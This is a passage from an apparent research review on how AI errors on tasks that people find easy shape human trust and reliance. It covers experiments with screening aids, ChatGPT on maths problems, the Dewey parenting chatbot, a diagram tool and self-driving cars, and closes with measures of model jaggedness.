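An easy error may also lower trust because the person knows she would have got the case right. In the framework of Dzindolet and colleagues, people decide whether to use an aid by comparing how reliable they think it is with how reliable they think they are. They call the result the aid's perceived utility. Making an aid more accurate will not lead people to use it more unless they come to think it is better than they are. Task difficulty affects both judgments.

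Errors creep in on both sides too. People tend to overrate their own performance and, at least at first, to overrate the machine's.

If the inspector made this comparison separately for each scan, an easy error would have a limited effect. She would rely on the aid less for easy scans, where she doesn't need it, and just as much for hard ones, where it is still better than she is.

Case-by-case comparison therefore cannot explain the disagreement on difficult trials in 2006, but a single overall comparison might. Someone who sees the machine miss an obvious target and thinks "I'm better than this thing" may apply that judgment to every case, including those where she is close to guessing.

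If nobody told her the answers, she would judge the aid on a misleading record, because she would count every disagreement on a hard scan as the aid's mistake, even when it was right and could have helped her.

People can strongly favour themselves in this kind of comparison. In one set of experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, students looked at each terrain photograph for about three quarters of a second, decided whether it contained a soldier, and then saw an automated aid's decision. At the end they chose whether their own decisions or the aid's would determine their reward, which was 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer on ten random trials. Even among students who had learned that the aid was far better than they were, 81 percent chose their own.

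Distrust only partly explained why people did not rely on the aid. In one of the experiments, 23 percent of participants explained their choice by saying that they trusted the aid less than themselves. Some others felt they ought to earn the reward by their own work. Reliance can therefore be low for reasons unrelated to which errors the aid made.

The timing of the advice also seems to matter. In a similar experiment, students saw the aid's decision before they gave their own, and they erred in the opposite direction. They were more likely to follow the aid when it was wrong (27 percent of those trials) than to reject its advice when it was right (13 percent of those trials). Comparing the aid with oneself may have more influence when a person has already committed to an answer.

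The most direct evidence for self-comparison comes from Yang and colleagues, who found that participants lost slightly more trust in the machine when they had first answered correctly on their own, though the difference was only marginally significant. In the trivia experiment, participants who thought they had done well on a set of questions rated the AI slightly below themselves, and those who thought they had done badly rated it well above themselves. People seem to think a machine's help is for questions they find hard, so they are likely to keep relying on it for those questions even after it gets an easy one wrong.

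Self-comparison and human projection are hard to tell apart in most experiments, because a case that is easy for most people is usually easy for the participant too. They predict different reactions in someone who is unusually bad at the task. Suppose a poor speller sees a chatbot misspell a common word that he would also have misspelled, but that he knows most people would get right. He should lose a lot of trust in the chatbot if he judges it by what people in general find easy, but very little if he judges it against himself.

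## Do easy errors make people think a machine is less accurate?

Papenmeier and colleagues measured how accurate people think a source of answers is after it fails on easy or hard cases, as did Dreyfuss and Raux. Papenmeier and colleagues left participants to spot the errors themselves, while Dreyfuss and Raux showed people a single result and told them whether it was right, so nobody could overlook a mistake.

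### Eight wrong labels out of thirty

Papenmeier and colleagues first measured how hard the shoppers' sentences were for people by asking 54 online workers whether each one described a laptop or a jacket. At least ten workers judged each sentence. They called a sentence easy if every worker got it right, difficult if about 70 to 80 percent did, and impossible if 40 to 60 percent did, which is about what people would score by guessing. Even the impossible sentences had a right answer, because each shopper had set out to describe one product or the other.

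With only ten workers, a sentence that one person in ten gets wrong still has a 35 percent chance of passing as easy. But the later results support the sorting, because participants accepted 99 or 100 percent of the labels on easy sentences when those labels were all correct.

In the main experiment, 225 people, in five groups of 45, each saw 30 sentences, one at a time. Each sentence came with a label, "jacket" or "laptop", and participants said whether the label was correct. At the end they estimated how many of the 30 labels were correct.

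Three of the groups saw the same ten easy, ten difficult and ten impossible sentences with eight wrong labels, so the true accuracy was 73 percent. These three groups differed only in which sentences were mislabeled. Another group saw the same sentences with no errors, and the last saw 30 easy sentences with no errors.

| Wrong labels | Labels that participants accepted | Perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|
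| 8, all on easy sentences | 64% | 66% |
| 8, all on difficult sentences | 79% | 73% |
| 8, all on impossible sentences | 86% | 78% |
| None, same 30 sentences | 89% | 82% |
| None, 30 easy sentences | 99% | 95% |

The groups that saw errors all differed significantly from one another in how accurate they thought the machine was. On average, people thought it had made about ten mistakes when the errors were on easy sentences, eight when they were on difficult ones, and between six and seven when they were on impossible ones. The 7-point gap in perceived accuracy between the easy and difficult groups is about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect.

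People who saw difficult errors estimated the accuracy correctly, but probably by coincidence. The group that saw the same sentences with perfect labels estimated only 82 percent, so people evidently doubt some correct labels when a sentence is vague. They also overlook some wrong labels, and here the two mistakes roughly cancelled out. Compared with that 82 percent, eight easy errors lowered perceived accuracy by 16 points, eight difficult errors by 9, and eight impossible errors by 4, while true accuracy fell by 27 points in all three cases.

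The comparison between easy and difficult sentences matters most for the easy-error claim. An error on an impossible sentence hardly counts as a hard error, because nothing in the sentence would let a person or a machine find the right answer. The "difficult" sentences were only moderately hard, since most people still got them right. A bigger difference in difficulty for people might have produced a bigger gap, provided they could still tell that the hard sentences had a right answer.

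Papenmeier and colleagues also asked participants to rate the quality of the labelling from 1 (very poor) to 7 (excellent). The average ratings were 5.29 for easy errors, 5.49 for difficult ones and 5.87 for impossible ones. The ratings for easy and difficult errors did not differ significantly (p = .449), so it is not clear that people who counted two more mistakes thought the work was worse. A seven-point scale may be too coarse to pick up a difference of this size in groups of 45.

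### What people failed to notice

Most of the difference in perceived accuracy seems to come from which errors people noticed. The group with errors on easy sentences accepted 21 percent of the labels on those sentences. Two of those ten labels were right, so someone who spotted every error would have accepted 20 percent.

The group with errors on impossible sentences accepted 67 percent of the labels on those sentences, although again only two of the ten were right. On average, they accepted at least 4.7 of the eight wrong labels, even if they accepted both correct ones. By the same reasoning, people accepted an average of at least 3.8 of the eight wrong labels on difficult sentences. Several participants said they agreed with the label whenever they were in doubt.

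There is little evidence in the figures that people also gave obvious mistakes extra weight because they were easier to recall. If they had, the people who saw those mistakes should have estimated an accuracy below the share of labels they had accepted, but they estimated 66 percent after accepting 64 percent. The other four groups gave estimates below their acceptance rates, probably because they remembered being unsure about some of the labels they had accepted.

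If everyone had reported the share of labels they had accepted, the gap between easy and impossible errors would have been 22 points instead of 12. Memory could still have an effect in everyday use. Participants gave their estimates right after the last sentence, in a study that took about 12 minutes, whereas an inspector may have to judge her luggage aid months after it missed the rifle.

The experiment also cannot show whether people judge machines differently from how they judge other people, because the researchers deliberately did not tell participants who or what had produced the labels. The researchers had written the labels themselves to control where the errors fell. Participants therefore had no particular reason to expect the near perfection that people often expect of machines. When they explained the mistakes, they pointed to the same vague wording that they had found difficult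 themselves. This looks like human projection, though some may have been picturing a human labeller.

Participants also got no feedback, so the results apply best to situations where people judge a system's answers without ever learning the correct ones. They don't show whether easy errors would still count for more if people could see every error.

### Predicting ChatGPT's answers

Dreyfuss and Raux removed the problem of unnoticed errors in their beliefs experiment, run in December 2023 with their set of school mathematics problems. In *Human learning about AI performance*, a plan filed the day before the planned start, Raux (2023) predicted that people would expect both humans and ChatGPT to do worse on problems that humans find hard. Raux also predicted that people would be less confident of success on a hard problem after seeing a failure on an easy problem than after seeing a failure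 on a different hard one.

In one part of the experiment, 911 people estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved each of a series of problems. Another 222 did the same for a randomly chosen participant. Neither group knew about the other, and the word "difficulty" never appeared in the experiment, so participants had few hints about what the researchers expected.

Participants first solved ten problems and gave an estimate for each. They could earn ten cents per estimate, under a rule that rewarded them for reporting their true beliefs. Fewer than a quarter of the ChatGPT group had used such a system before, so the researchers began by showing them examples of its output, including a cover letter and an attempt at a logic puzzle.

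For each percentage-point increase in the share of people who fail a problem, participants' estimates of the chance of solving it fell by 0.32 points for ChatGPT and 0.67 points for a person. This measure of difficulty explained about 12 percent of the variation in the estimates for ChatGPT and 39 percent for people.

The correct slope for people is −1, because the researchers define difficulty as the share of people who fail. Participants therefore underestimated how much difficulty affects other people's success. They overestimated its effect on ChatGPT, whose actual success rate on these problems hardly changed with difficulty for people.

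The shallower slope for ChatGPT may mean that people project human difficulty onto it at about half strength. Dreyfuss and Raux point out that the slope could also be shallower because people think ChatGPT has more ability, or because they think ability and difficulty combine differently for a machine. For example, someone with more ability in mathematics will solve both easy and fairly hard problems, so her results will vary less with difficulty.

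To check this, they looked at the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people. This group's slope was much closer to the one for ChatGPT, which suggests that higher expectations account for some of the difference. But the check is weak. The group had only about 22 people, and anyone who gives high estimates for nearly every problem will have a shallow slope almost by definition.

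### What one failure did to beliefs

The next part of the experiment comes closer to testing the easy-error claim. Each participant solved a new problem from the hardest tenth and estimated the chance that ChatGPT, or the other person, had solved it too. The researchers then showed whether ChatGPT, or the same person, had solved a different problem, taken from either the easiest or the hardest tenth. Participants then estimated the chance for the original problem again and could earn up to 30 cents for this second estimate. The analysis covers 830 people who judged ChatGPT, with around 200 in each of the four conditions, and 231 who judged a person.

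Beliefs about accuracy fell further after a failure on an easier problem, as predicted in the plan. Each additional point of difficulty reduced the fall by 0.076 percentage points for ChatGPT and 0.159 for a person. The easy and hard problems participants saw were about 68 points of difficulty apart. Failing on a hard problem instead of an easy one therefore reduced the fall by about 5 percentage points for ChatGPT and 11 for a person.

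Participants always predicted performance on a hard problem. Raux gives two reasons in the plan. Testing easy problems too would have meant splitting participants into more groups, and estimates of ChatGPT's chances on easy problems already averaged over 90 percent, leaving little room for them to rise after a success. The experiment therefore does not show how an easy error affects what people expect on other easy problems.

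The choice does make the result for failures more informative, though. A failure on an easy problem made people more pessimistic about a hard problem than a failure on another hard problem did. The ability model predicts this, whereas reasoning only from similarity should have produced the opposite. The result resembles the disagreement on difficult trials in the 2006 study.

A success on a hard problem changed participants' beliefs more than a failure on an easy one did. Similarity may help explain this. Both results are evidence of ability, but participants were predicting performance on hard problems, and the easy failure was on a very different kind of problem.

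In the mathematics experiment, people gave a lot of credit for successes on hard cases. This counts against the idea that people think worse of an aid that fails on easy cases because they give its hard successes too little credit. But they saw just one result, labelled as correct, and someone using an aid on difficult cases may not know that it got them right.

### Which explanations fit

Participants learned whether the answer was right, so differences in how many errors they noticed cannot explain the result. This is the main advantage over the experiment with sentences, where such differences could explain the whole gap.

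The difference between easy and hard failures was twice as large for people as for ChatGPT. This is weaker evidence than it first seems against the idea that people lose trust because they expect machines to be nearly perfect, since participants had also expected a bigger difference between easy and hard problems for people. Their estimates for a person fell from about 85 percent on the easiest problems to 30 percent on the hardest, a drop of 55 points, compared with only about 25 points for ChatGPT.

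In both cases, the extra loss of confidence after an easy failure was about a fifth of the difference in what people had expected. This is what we would see if people reacted to how far a result fell short of their expectations. It also fits the ability model, and we cannot tell from the experiment which explanation is right.

The study also provides little evidence about how participants compared themselves with ChatGPT. Participants saw ChatGPT's result on one problem and predicted its result on another. They solved only the second problem themselves, so there is no record of whether they could have done better than ChatGPT on the first.

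The study's materials might have made easy failures look worse than ease alone would. The researchers showed ChatGPT's full output along with the result, partly because some of its failures were hard to believe. Participants may have reacted to bizarre reasoning as well as to ChatGPT failing a problem that most people would have got right. The researchers also drew each kind of result from only ten problems, so a few odd examples could have had some influence.

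Experience may matter too, since most of these participants had never used a language model. People who use one every day probably project less, so they might react less to a failure on an easy mathematics problem. Or they might react less to any single failure, whether the problem is easy or hard, because they have seen the model succeed on many similar problems.

### Is five points a lot?

After a single failure by ChatGPT, perceived accuracy differed by about 5 percentage points depending on whether the failure was on an easy or a hard case. In the experiment with sentences, the difference was about 7 points after eight errors in 30. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the second includes errors that people failed to notice, but both suggest a modest effect on belief.

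A five-point difference in perceived accuracy could change whether someone uses a machine she thinks is about as good as she is. It would not change the decision of someone who thinks the machine has a 90 percent chance of being right and she has a 60 percent chance.

The diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues is the closest thing to a replication with a generative AI tool. They asked people before and after the task how much they expected AI to help them, using statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity". Easy errors lowered these scores by 0.09 points more than hard errors did, with a standard error of 0.05. The reported p-value of .036 comes from a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about .07. The questions were about AI in general, so they measure at best indirectly how accurate people thought the diagram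 tool was.

Projection itself has more support. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which people predicted the choices that the language model GPT-4o would make on behalf of a human user. The researchers compared the average prediction for each problem with the average choices made by the model and by people, and found that participants overestimated how similar the model's choices were to people's. The experiment tested predictions about what the model would choose, not what it would find difficult, and did not test reactions to errors.

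*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) examined how quickly people revise their beliefs about an AI system's accuracy. In the study, 240 people used a simulated AI system for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The system had a fixed accuracy in each kind of task, and the researchers did not vary whether its errors fell on easy or hard cases.

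The benchmark was a standard model in which a person's initial belief works like a record of imagined past results. Someone who starts with the equivalent of eight successes and two failures believes the system is 80 percent accurate. If she then sees one failure, she should lower her estimate to 8 out of 11, or about 73 percent. Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have under the model, which would put the person in the example at roughly 76 percent.

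This benchmark treats every failure the same, however easy the task, so it predicts no easy-error effect. For someone with that starting belief, one failure should lower perceived accuracy by about 7 points, which is not much more than the 5-point difference between an easy and a hard failure in the mathematics experiment. With a stronger starting belief, the drop would be smaller.

Biswas and colleagues also found that beliefs about a system's accuracy carry over to other tasks. People who ended one task believing the system was 10 points more accurate started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. If losses of confidence carry over at the same rate, the 5-point drop after an easy error in mathematics would lower people's estimate for the next kind of task by 1.5 to 2 points. In the same experiment, these beliefs were the main influence on whether people accepted the system's output,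 so even a modest change in belief could affect how much they use it.

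## Do easy errors change whether people use a machine?

Two experiments that measured use directly had different results. Dreyfuss and Raux found that parents were less willing to use a chatbot after seeing it make mistakes a person would be very unlikely to make. Anthis and colleagues found that people would pay about as much for a diagram tool that had failed on simple diagrams as for one that had failed on complex ones.

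### A chatbot for parents

The chatbot, called Dewey, answers questions on ParentData, a website about pregnancy and parenting that the economist Emily Oster created in 2020. A language model condensed the site's articles into short questions and answers, which the staff then checked. When a parent types a question, Dewey scores how closely it matches each stored question and shows the answer to the best match if the score is high enough. Its advice is therefore sound, but it sometimes answers a different question from the one the parent asked.

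One parent asked which car seat was best to buy and got a paragraph about choosing a brand of baby food. Another asked nearly the same question and was told that a car seat is safest in the back of the car. Neither answer helps, but the second is at least about car seats.

Dreyfuss and Raux measured this difference by asking parents how likely a reasonable person was to misunderstand the question in the same way. The median estimate was 0.5 percent for the baby food answer and 13 percent for the one about where to install the seat. Other parents rated how useful each answer was. The researchers chose five pairs from about 2,200 real conversations. In each pair, two users had asked the same thing and received equally useless answers, but one answer was much stranger than the other.

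In July and August 2024, 905 people who had children, were expecting one or were trying to conceive each saw five conversations with the chatbot Dewey. The first three answers were good and the last two were useless. For 451 participants, the useless answers misunderstood the question in a more human way, and for the other 454 in a stranger way. After each conversation, participants estimated the chance that Dewey would answer a random parenting question correctly and rated their trust in it from 1 to 7. At the end they could have a link to either Dewey or a collection of more than 500 parenting articles, both free.

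Perceived accuracy and trust fell in both groups after the useless answers, but perceived accuracy fell 80 percent more and trust 75 percent more in the group that saw the stranger errors. Using regressions, the researchers estimated the gap in perceived accuracy at 14 points after the first useless answer, and their results imply about 17 points after the second. The 14-point gap is nearly three times the difference the same researchers had found between an easy and a hard failure in mathematics.

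The stranger errors also made people less likely to use Dewey. Of those who saw them, 39 percent chose the link to Dewey, compared with 49 percent of the other group (p = .005). Over the next three weeks, 1.3 percent of the first group and 3.3 percent of the second asked Dewey at least one question (p = .045).

Those last percentages represent 6 and 15 people. If one more person in the group with the stranger errors had used Dewey, the p-value would have been about .08. The researchers recognised returning participants by their IP address, so they would have missed anyone who later opened the site from a different connection.

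The choice of link is stronger evidence. *Human assessment of chatbot misunderstandings* (Raux 2024), the plan for the experiment, lists it as a main outcome, along with trust and perceived accuracy, and lists later use as a secondary one. But choosing a free link doesn't commit anyone to using the chatbot. Among people who chose the link and had not known the website before, only 6.5 percent of one group and 2.3 percent of the other went on to use the chatbot.

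### Odd errors and easy errors

The Dewey experiment varied how closely a useless answer resembled a human mistake, not how hard the question was for people. Almost anyone would understand a question about the best car seat, so both useless answers to it were easy errors.

A machine can make an odd error on a hard case. If a luggage-screening aid mistakes a blurred blade for a ruler, the error is ordinary. Mistaking the same blade for a banana is odd, but the case is just as hard.

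Dreyfuss and Raux also explain the reaction to odd errors by projection, with people assuming that texts that seem similar to them also seem similar to the machine. A person who answered a question about car seats with advice on baby food almost certainly wasn't listening, so parents who get that answer from Dewey conclude that it is a poor chatbot. But Dewey chooses answers by its own measure of similarity, which ranked the baby food question as the closest match. Parents rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as highly useful.

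The stranger answers may also have been slightly less useful. In at least four of the five pairs, parents rated them less useful on average, by 0.14 to 0.57 points on a five-point scale. None of these differences was significant, but only about 26 parents rated each answer, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected. However, the gap in link choices was still about nine points after the researchers adjusted for usefulness.

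It is harder to rule out that people overlooked some of the more human errors, since nobody told them which answers were useless. One user had asked whether she could have chicken salad while pregnant, and Dewey's reply began with "Absolutely" and recommended leafy greens. A parent who read it quickly might have thought it answered the question. The stranger answer in that pair was about chicken liver, which is more obviously wrong. The researchers urged people to read carefully and put the last two questions in a box of a different colour, which probably made such oversights less common. Still, unnoticed errors may explain some of the 10-point difference in link choices, as they explained most of the difference when Papenmeier and colleagues used shoppers' sentences.

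### Bidding for a diagram tool

Anthis and colleagues had 577 American adults, recruited to match the population in age, gender and race, pay for the machine. Each participant watched a tool attempt ten diagrams using prompts from a hypothetical user. Before seeing each result, they guessed whether the tool would succeed, and they earned ten cents for each correct guess.

Participants then received eight new diagrams to reproduce with their own prompts. Each diagram the tool drew correctly was worth 50 cents, but participants had to pay to use the tool. For each diagram, they entered the most they would pay, and the computer picked a random price. If their bid was at least as high as the price, they paid the price and used the tool. Otherwise, they kept their money.

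Under these rules, the best bid is exactly what the chance is worth. Someone who thinks the tool has a 60 percent chance of success should value its use at 30 cents. If she bids 40 and the price comes out at 35, she pays 5 cents too much. If she bids 20 and the price is 25, she misses a bargain. Her bid therefore roughly measures how likely she thinks success is, though people who dislike risk will bid less.

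Average bids fell as the number of errors rose, and both drops were statistically significant. The middle column below shows what a risk-neutral person would bid if she expected the tool to do as well on the new diagrams as on the first ten.

| Errors among the first ten diagrams | Bid that matches the record | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

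People bid about the same whether they had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams or complex ones. The average bids were 23 cents and 25 cents, respectively, though Anthis and colleagues give the difference as 1 cent after rounding (p = .161). They had also predicted a wider gap when people saw several errors, but it was 2 cents after one error and 1 cent after three or five.

The researchers also preregistered a test of whether making easy errors lowers bids at least as much as making two more errors, all of them hard, within a margin of 5 cents. Three easy errors passed this test against five hard ones (p = .016), while one easy error narrowly failed it against three hard ones (p = .050). Passing is weak evidence that easy errors are worse, because two additional errors of any kind lowered bids by only 2 or 3 cents. With a 5-cent margin, easy errors could pass even if they were no worse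 than hard ones.

### How far apart are the results?

Bids in this experiment responded only weakly to the tool's record. A bidder who took the record at face value would have bid 20 cents less after five errors than after one, but participants bid 6 cents less, about 30 percent of that difference. They may have thought that the new diagrams were different, or that their own prompts would be better or worse than the ones they had seen.

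Any effect of easy errors on belief would probably have shrunk in the same way. The 5-point difference between easy and hard failures in the mathematics experiment would be worth 2.5 cents of a 50-cent reward, and 30 percent of that is less than 1 cent. The comparison between easy and hard errors had a standard error of slightly more than 1 cent, so the experiment had less than a one-in-five chance of finding an effect that small significant.

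Anthis and colleagues chose a sample size to detect a difference of about 5 cents. Their result is compatible with anything from slightly higher bids after easy errors to bids 3 or 4 cents lower. A drop of 3 or 4 cents would mean that making easy errors rather than hard ones lowers bids as much as two additional errors. Even a drop as big as the 14-point gap in the Dewey experiment would be only about 2 cents here.

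So the diagram experiment is good evidence against a large effect on bids but weak evidence against a small one. The two experiments' results are statistically compatible, but they would lead a designer to worry about very different things.

### Was the hard task hard?

The difference in difficulty between the diagrams may have been too small to matter. The complex ones take a person longer to draw, but almost anyone could draw either kind correctly. Human difficulty was therefore probably close to zero for both, whereas the easy and hard problems in the mathematics experiment differed by about 68 points.

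The contrast was even weaker for people who saw five errors. Among the ten diagrams, the most complex of the five simplest was a chain of five boxes, and the simplest of the five most complex had five boxes and a fork. This may be one reason why additional errors did not widen the gap in bids.

A driving experiment had a similar problem. In *Whose Drive Is It Anyway?*, Mishler (2019) set out to test whether the 2006 finding of Madhavan and colleagues would hold for automated cars, using darkness to make the task difficult. The 122 students took seven simulated drives in a self-steering car, about half of them by day and half by night. In the fourth drive, the car met a construction site in its lane. Depending on the group, it avoided the site, asked the driver to take over, or failed to detect the site and carried on.

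Trust fell after the car failed and after it asked for help, and it recovered only partly over the next three drives. Whether the failure happened by day or by night made no significant difference (p = .80). But the students did not rate the night drives as harder than the day drives (p = .25). They seem to have judged difficulty by how the car performed, since they rated drives as harder when it had failed. If night did not seem harder to them, the experiment could not show whether a failure on an easy drive lowers trust more than a failure on a hard one.

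Crashes after the failure could also have hidden an effect. When the car did not detect the construction site, 10 of the 21 daytime drivers avoided a crash, but only 6 of the 21 nighttime drivers did. Yang and colleagues found that people lose more trust when a failure leads to a bad result, so any extra crashes at night would have lowered trust among the drivers who were expected to be more forgiving.

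### Errors that follow a pattern

Anthis and colleagues explain their own result differently. They distinguish between *alignment*, which is how well a tool's successes and failures match what the user expected, and *clarity*, which is how certain the user is about what the tool can do. A calculator is very unlike a person, since it excels at arithmetic and cannot hold a conversation, but people rely on it because they expect this of a calculator and know its limits.

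Alignment makes clarity easier to reach, because a person who already has roughly the right idea needs only a few examples to confirm it. But people can learn a surprising pattern if it is obvious or if they have enough experience with the tool. On this view, a tool that fails on simple diagrams can keep its users if they can see that simple diagrams are the problem.

The pattern of errors was easy to see in the diagram experiment. Participants saw the diagrams either from simplest to most complex or in the reverse order, so the errors all came at the beginning or the end. Someone who watched the tool fail on the three simplest diagrams and then draw the other seven correctly had a fairly clear picture of where it failed.

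A participant who understood the pattern might bid 10 cents for a simple diagram and 40 for a complex one after seeing easy errors, and do the opposite after seeing hard errors. The bidding stage had two easy diagrams, four in the middle and two hard ones, so her average bid would be about the same in both cases. Anthis and colleagues compared average bids, so their test could not distinguish people who ignored which diagrams the tool got wrong from people who paid close attention and relied on the tool appropriately.

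Parents who looked at Dewey had no such pattern to learn. They saw two misread questions and couldn't tell which question it would misread next. After the answer about installing a car seat, a parent could at least suppose that Dewey would stay on the topic, but after the baby food answer she couldn't be sure of that. The stranger errors therefore probably reduced clarity as well as alignment, which could explain why they put people off when the easy errors in the diagram experiment did not.

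This explanation fits the 2006 result less well. The aid in that study missed only easy targets, which is also a pattern, but people still disagreed with it more on difficult trials. Either they had not noticed the pattern or they did not trust it to continue.

Anthis and colleagues propose an experiment to separate the two factors. The tool's errors would either depend on something inconspicuous, such as unusual characters in the labels, or occur at random, and the researchers would also vary the difficulty of the diagrams. They expect an obscure pattern to reduce reliance more than one that runs against expectations. They also suggest telling some participants what the tool gets wrong.

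### What people believe and what they choose

The two experiments also gave people different choices. A parent who doubted Dewey could take the link to the articles, which were free and covered the same subjects. The group that saw the more humanlike errors split almost evenly between Dewey and the articles, so many people were probably close enough to indifferent that a modest loss of trust changed their choice.

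Participants in the diagram experiment could not draw the diagram by hand for the 50 cents, so their only alternative was to keep the money they would have spent. They therefore could not do the easy tasks themselves, which is one of the most natural reactions to an easy error. The experiment also provides little evidence about an inspector with a luggage aid, who can always inspect the luggage herself.

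Easy errors did lower participants' expectations of AI in general, so Anthis and colleagues suggest that a tool's errors may change what people believe about it without changing what they would pay for it. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, found a similar gap between trust and behaviour. Participants trusted incorrect advice less than correct advice but still accepted half of the incorrect advice. They also rejected about one in six correct recommendations.

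In the Dewey experiment both belief and behaviour changed, so the gap between them cannot be the whole explanation. But the effect looked smaller on measures closer to actual use. The stranger errors lowered perceived accuracy by about 17 points, the share of people who chose the link by 10, and the share who later asked a question by 2. The last drop could not have been much larger, because hardly anyone in either group came back to use the chatbot.

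### Familiarity with AI

People who know more about AI may react less to easy errors, because they have already heard that it fails in odd ways. In the plan for the Dewey experiment, Raux predicted weaker results among participants who were highly familiar with AI.

Anthis and colleagues found some support for the idea when they grouped participants by how often they read or watched anything about AI, including news, research papers and films. Among those who rarely or never did, people who had seen five easy errors bid significantly less than people who had seen five hard ones. There was no significant difference among those who followed AI more often. After five easy errors, people who rarely or never followed AI bid 9 cents less than everyone else, which is more than the difference between one error and five in the full sample.

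The researchers had not planned this analysis, which involved dozens of comparisons. The difference remained highly significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons, but that correction may not be enough. The main test used all 577 people and had a standard error of slightly more than 1 cent. A comparison within one of the six groups involves about 96 people, so its standard error should be more than twice as large, but some in this analysis are about the same size as the main test's. The calculation may have counted each person's eight bids as independent evidence, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

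The question was also about reading and watching, not about using AI. Someone who never follows the news about chatbots may use one every day at work and know its weaknesses well.

If familiarity does matter, the results of an experiment also depend on its date. In the mathematics experiment of late 2023, 24 percent of the participants who judged ChatGPT had ever used an AI system. By the summer of 2024, about 37 percent of the parents who judged Dewey had used one. When the diagram experiment appeared in April 2026, many more people had seen a capable system make a silly mistake. Parents who now use chatbots regularly might be less put off by the baby food answer than those who saw it in 2024.

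## Is failing an easy task good evidence that an AI system is weak?

People who use chatbots every day may react less to an error on an easy task, and they may be right to. The ability model justifies a sharp loss of trust only if the tasks that people find hard are also hard for the machine, and if one ability underlies all the tasks.

Dreyfuss and Raux note that the model implies a consistent ranking. A more able machine should do at least as well as a less able one on every task, and a task that is harder for one machine should be at least as hard for all the others. They consider it largely an open question whether AI systems have such a ranking.

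Suppose a teacher is trying out a program that solves maths problems. She thinks she is equally likely to have a good version, which is right 82 percent of the time, or a poor one, which is right 67 percent of the time. Each version is as accurate on problems people find hard as on problems they find easy. If she sees the program fail once, the chance that she has the good version falls from 50 percent to 35 percent. An error on 7 + 5 is therefore evidence that she has the poor version, but no stronger evidence than an error on a problem that defeats most adults.

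If different tasks draw on different abilities, she should also limit how far her doubts about one task extend to others. Suppose that, across many programs, skill at arithmetic and skill at marking essays correlate at 0.3. If an error lowers her estimate of the program's arithmetic skill by one standard deviation, it should lower her estimate of its essay marking by only 0.3 standard deviations.

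### Do machines fail where people do?

In August 2023, Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT 3.5 each of 414 maths problems once, as plain text, and graded only its final answer. It solved 82 percent of them, compared with 67 percent for the adults they recruited. It failed about a fifth of the problems however hard people found them, so it did worse than people on the easiest ones and much better on the hardest. Many of the problems were not available online, so ChatGPT is unlikely to have simply memorised the answers.

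How difficult people found the tasks explained only 0.2 percent of the variation in ChatGPT's results. Its success rate fell by about 0.1 points for each extra point of difficulty, with a standard error just as large. The data are consistent with a gentle slope, but not with anything close to the slope for people, whose success rate falls one point for each point of difficulty. Dreyfuss and Raux stress that the model was already old and that they don't mean the result to describe the best systems.

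Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, found a much closer match between people and machines. They tested 32 language models from three families, including OpenAI's GPT models up to GPT-4. The tasks were to add numbers of up to 100 digits, unscramble words, name the largest city near a given place, answer science questions and edit text, for example by extracting the domain from an email address. To measure difficulty, the researchers asked participants how likely people were to fail, then used the answers to convert simple features of the tasks, such as the number of letters in an anagram, into an expected rate of human failure.

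All the models did worse as tasks got harder for people, and the correlations were high for every kind of task, except for the BLOOM family on addition. But the models also failed some of the easiest tasks. No model in Meta's LLaMA family got 60 percent right at the lowest difficulty level. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on tasks of medium or high difficulty and did not clearly improve on easy ones.

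Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models had no range of difficulty in which errors were improbable, though they report one exception, GPT-4's answers to science questions, which were almost perfect up to medium difficulty. Some of their easier tasks were also not that easy for people. They expected about 18 percent of people to fail to make a word from the letters "efe", and more than 90 percent to fail each of their three sample questions about cities.

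Their two findings are compatible because a model's success rate can fall steeply as tasks get harder without starting at 100 percent. A model that solves 90 percent of the easiest tasks and 20 percent of the hardest has a success rate that follows human difficulty closely, but it still gets one in ten of the easiest tasks wrong.

The contrast with ChatGPT's flat record in mathematics probably comes from the choice of tasks. Adding two 100-digit numbers takes more steps than adding two short ones, so both people and machines make more mistakes. Adults often fail school maths problems because they have forgotten the method, but a language model trained on many examples of the method doesn't have that problem.

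The comparison between GPT-4 and its predecessor is a more serious problem for the ability model. Suppose, using invented figures, that two systems both fail 10 percent of easy tasks, but the better one fails 40 percent of hard tasks and the weaker one fails 70 percent. Someone who sees an easy error learns nothing about which system she has. If she sees a hard error, the chance that she has the better one falls from 50 percent to 36 percent. The hard error is therefore better evidence of weakness in this example, even though both systems fail more often on the tasks people find hard.

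Zhou and colleagues suggest that models might improve this way because larger training sets may contain more difficult examples, and because developers want high total scores, which they can get without solving every easy item. The study left out models that use tools or reason at length before answering. In a follow-up document, the researchers list dozens of similar failures by newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these are anecdotes, and those models are now long out of date.

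### How uneven are current systems?

Researchers call a system jagged if it succeeds at tasks people find hard and fails at tasks they find easy. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure this. For each task, they subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation of the human scores. They cap extreme values, for instance at 3 standard deviations. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these values across all tasks, so a model that is equally far ahead of people on every task has an index of 0.

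They worked through an example with two of Google's models, using a mathematics competition (AIME) and a set of visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1). The figures in brackets are distances from the human average, in standard deviations.

| | Mathematics, out of 15 | Visual puzzles | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 6.24 | 64.2% | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 (+1.99) | 41% (−1.02) | 1.50 |
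| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 (+2.29) | 75% (+0.47) | 0.91 |

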